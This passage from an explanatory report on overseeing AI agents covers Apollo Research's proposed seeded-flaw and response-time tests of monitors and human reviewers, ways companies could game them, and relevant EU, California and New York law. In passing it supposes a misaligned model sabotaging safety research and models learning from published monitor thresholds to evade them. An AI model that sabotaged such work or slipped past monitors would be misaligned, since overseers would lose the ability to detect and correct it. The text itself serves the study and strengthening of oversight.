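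Waiting also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei uses this to explain why not building AI also does harm. Some of the delayed benefits would be to safety. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A cap on all agents would slow that work. Anthropic tries to avoid this by exempting safety work from its 14-day wait, according to Freedom Bunker. But the exemption lets a model that people have barely studied do the research meant to keep models safe, the work a misaligned model would have the most reason to sabotage.

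Another objection is that AI monitors review better than people do, so waiting for people to read more would achieve little. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI acted on a version of this view when they gave Codex an AI reviewer in place of routine human approval. Naito replies that a monitor that can make mistakes needs checking too, and that a person who approves its verdict without checking has certified something nobody reviewed. Naito also argues that even if AI makes fewer errors per item than people do, total failures rise when volume grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, halving the error rate while tripling the volume produces 50 percent more failures.

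Better ranking of the flags finds more problems for the same effort than more human reading does. But a developer still needs people to measure how good the monitors are, which takes hundreds of careful readings, not millions. It therefore makes much more sense to hold a run until monitors and reviewers have passed a test than until people have read more of the transcripts. Competition is also a weaker objection to a test, because a company can do the testing while work continues and loses time only if the result is bad.

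Other critics object to who would set the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei would give regulators great power without explaining who controls them, and that rules written around the largest companies would shut out newcomers. Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

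### Apollo's test of detection

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose two measures of how well a company reviews its agents. The first is the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. They note that American clinical laboratories already face a similar test, in which they must process samples whose results only the inspectors know, or face sanctions.

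This measure has an ambiguity that could completely change the result. Suppose a tester plants 200 flaws:

- 20 are in sessions that no monitor covers.
- Monitors flag 162 of the other 180.
- Automated filtering sends 81 of the flagged cases to people.
- People recognise 65 of those.

If a monitor's flag counts as catching a flaw, 38 flaws (19 percent) got past, but the number rises to 135 (67.5 percent) if a person has to recognise the flaw. A company could truthfully publish the lower figure, and readers might assume that someone had dealt with the other 81 percent. At Anthropic, where people read about one flag in 2,000, the gap could be much wider. Companies should therefore report how many flaws get past each stage.

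A company could also raise its score without improving its review by planting obvious flaws, warning reviewers that a test is coming, or tuning its monitors to the kinds of flaw the test uses. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that even honest tests probably overstate how well review detects real flaws. Having outsiders choose new flaws for each test would help.

Outsiders could misread the results too. If one company misses 30 percent of subtle flaws and another misses 5 percent of obvious ones, the first may well have the better reviewers. A fair comparison would need flaws of similar difficulty, but if every company used the same ones, details would soon leak. Small tests can also make a company's reviewers look better than they are. A company that catches all of 30 planted flaws could still miss 10 percent in the long run. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses less than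 5 percent, it would have to catch 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

Planting flaws in live work is itself risky. If a tester hides a backdoor in real code and everyone misses it, somebody has to remove it before the code reaches users. The tester therefore needs a complete list of the planted flaws, and no agent at the company should be able to read it.

Approval decisions also need a test, because a checkpoint achieves nothing if the person in charge accepts whatever the agents recommend. For major decisions that a company reserves for people, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring how many the decision-makers reject. For example, a company could submit a safety case with a serious gap alongside the real ones.

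### Apollo's test of speed

The second measure is the total time from an agent's action to an adequate remedy, including the time spent waiting for the action to be flagged and for a human to review it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a government could treat a sudden increase as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed and that it may need to intervene.

An average review time can hide the slowest cases. Suppose people resolve 95 of 100 flags within an hour, and the other 5 are still open after a month. The average is under an hour because it includes only resolved flags. A company should report how many flags remain open, how old they are, and how long the slowest cases took. It could also make its review times look shorter by measuring from when an action is flagged instead of when it happens, or by dismissing difficult flags as false alarms.

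A slow review isn't always bad, since investigating properly takes longer than clicking "dismiss". Developers should therefore measure the time taken to stop the agent separately from the time taken to finish the investigation. Stopping the agent needs to be quick, but the investigation can take weeks if the agent is no longer running.

Response times cover only the problems that someone notices. A company with a weak monitor may have few flags and answer them quickly, so its response times mean little unless its detection rate is also known. If it makes the monitor more sensitive, it will probably catch more problems, but the queue will grow and responses will take longer.

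A company could reasonably say that review had caught up if flaws planted by outsiders as a test rarely went unnoticed, the company could stop an agent before serious harm was likely, and the number of open cases wasn't growing. It would have to show this again for each significantly different model. The acceptable rate of missed flaws depends on what the agents can reach, so a company might accept a higher rate for agents in a sealed sandbox than for agents with access to its monitoring software.

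### What companies could keep secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Publishing details of the planted flaws would spoil the next test, and publishing a monitor's instructions and thresholds would help attackers avoid it. It might also help the company's own models avoid the monitor, because published text can end up in training data. Transcripts may contain customers' data or working attacks.

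A company can still publish how many flaws a tester planted, who chose them, how many got past each stage, what share of activity the test covered and how long the slowest responses took. A breakdown by type of flaw is more sensitive because it shows which attacks usually succeed, so a company could give that to a government in confidence. Pistillo and colleagues likewise recommend confidential reports to government, checked by independent assessors.

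Those assessors would need real access. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's November study of Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment so far, but most of the decisive evidence is redacted in the published version, and the study left out a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, resist automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must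 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

"High-risk" covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to the products from August 2027. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

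Article 14 hardly applies to work inside an AI laboratory. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company's internal coding agents may count as in service, but writing research code isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A laboratory that used AI to choose among job applicants would have to arrange human oversight of that system, but Article 14 wouldn't require any for the agents building its next model.

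Separate EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer. They require developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and developers that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to send safety reports to the AI Office. But neither these rules nor Article 14 sets a minimum amount of human review, and Naito points out that Article 14 assumes that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

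California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of such risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU laws, and it covers internal models "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

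SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how many people review transcripts, what share they read, or how many problems they miss. A developer could satisfy it with a general description of its monitoring. But the law does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised in its framework to test its reviewers every quarter would be legally required to do so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain why.

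New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles the California law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Like the California law, it does not require figures on review capacity. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws largely do not require companies to provide specific information about how much work and review they hand over to agents.

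The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The auditor is supposed to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The four layers don't require companies to publish anything about review capacity, but if a company agreed, the auditor could run a seeded-flaw test under the third layer and give the results to the board.
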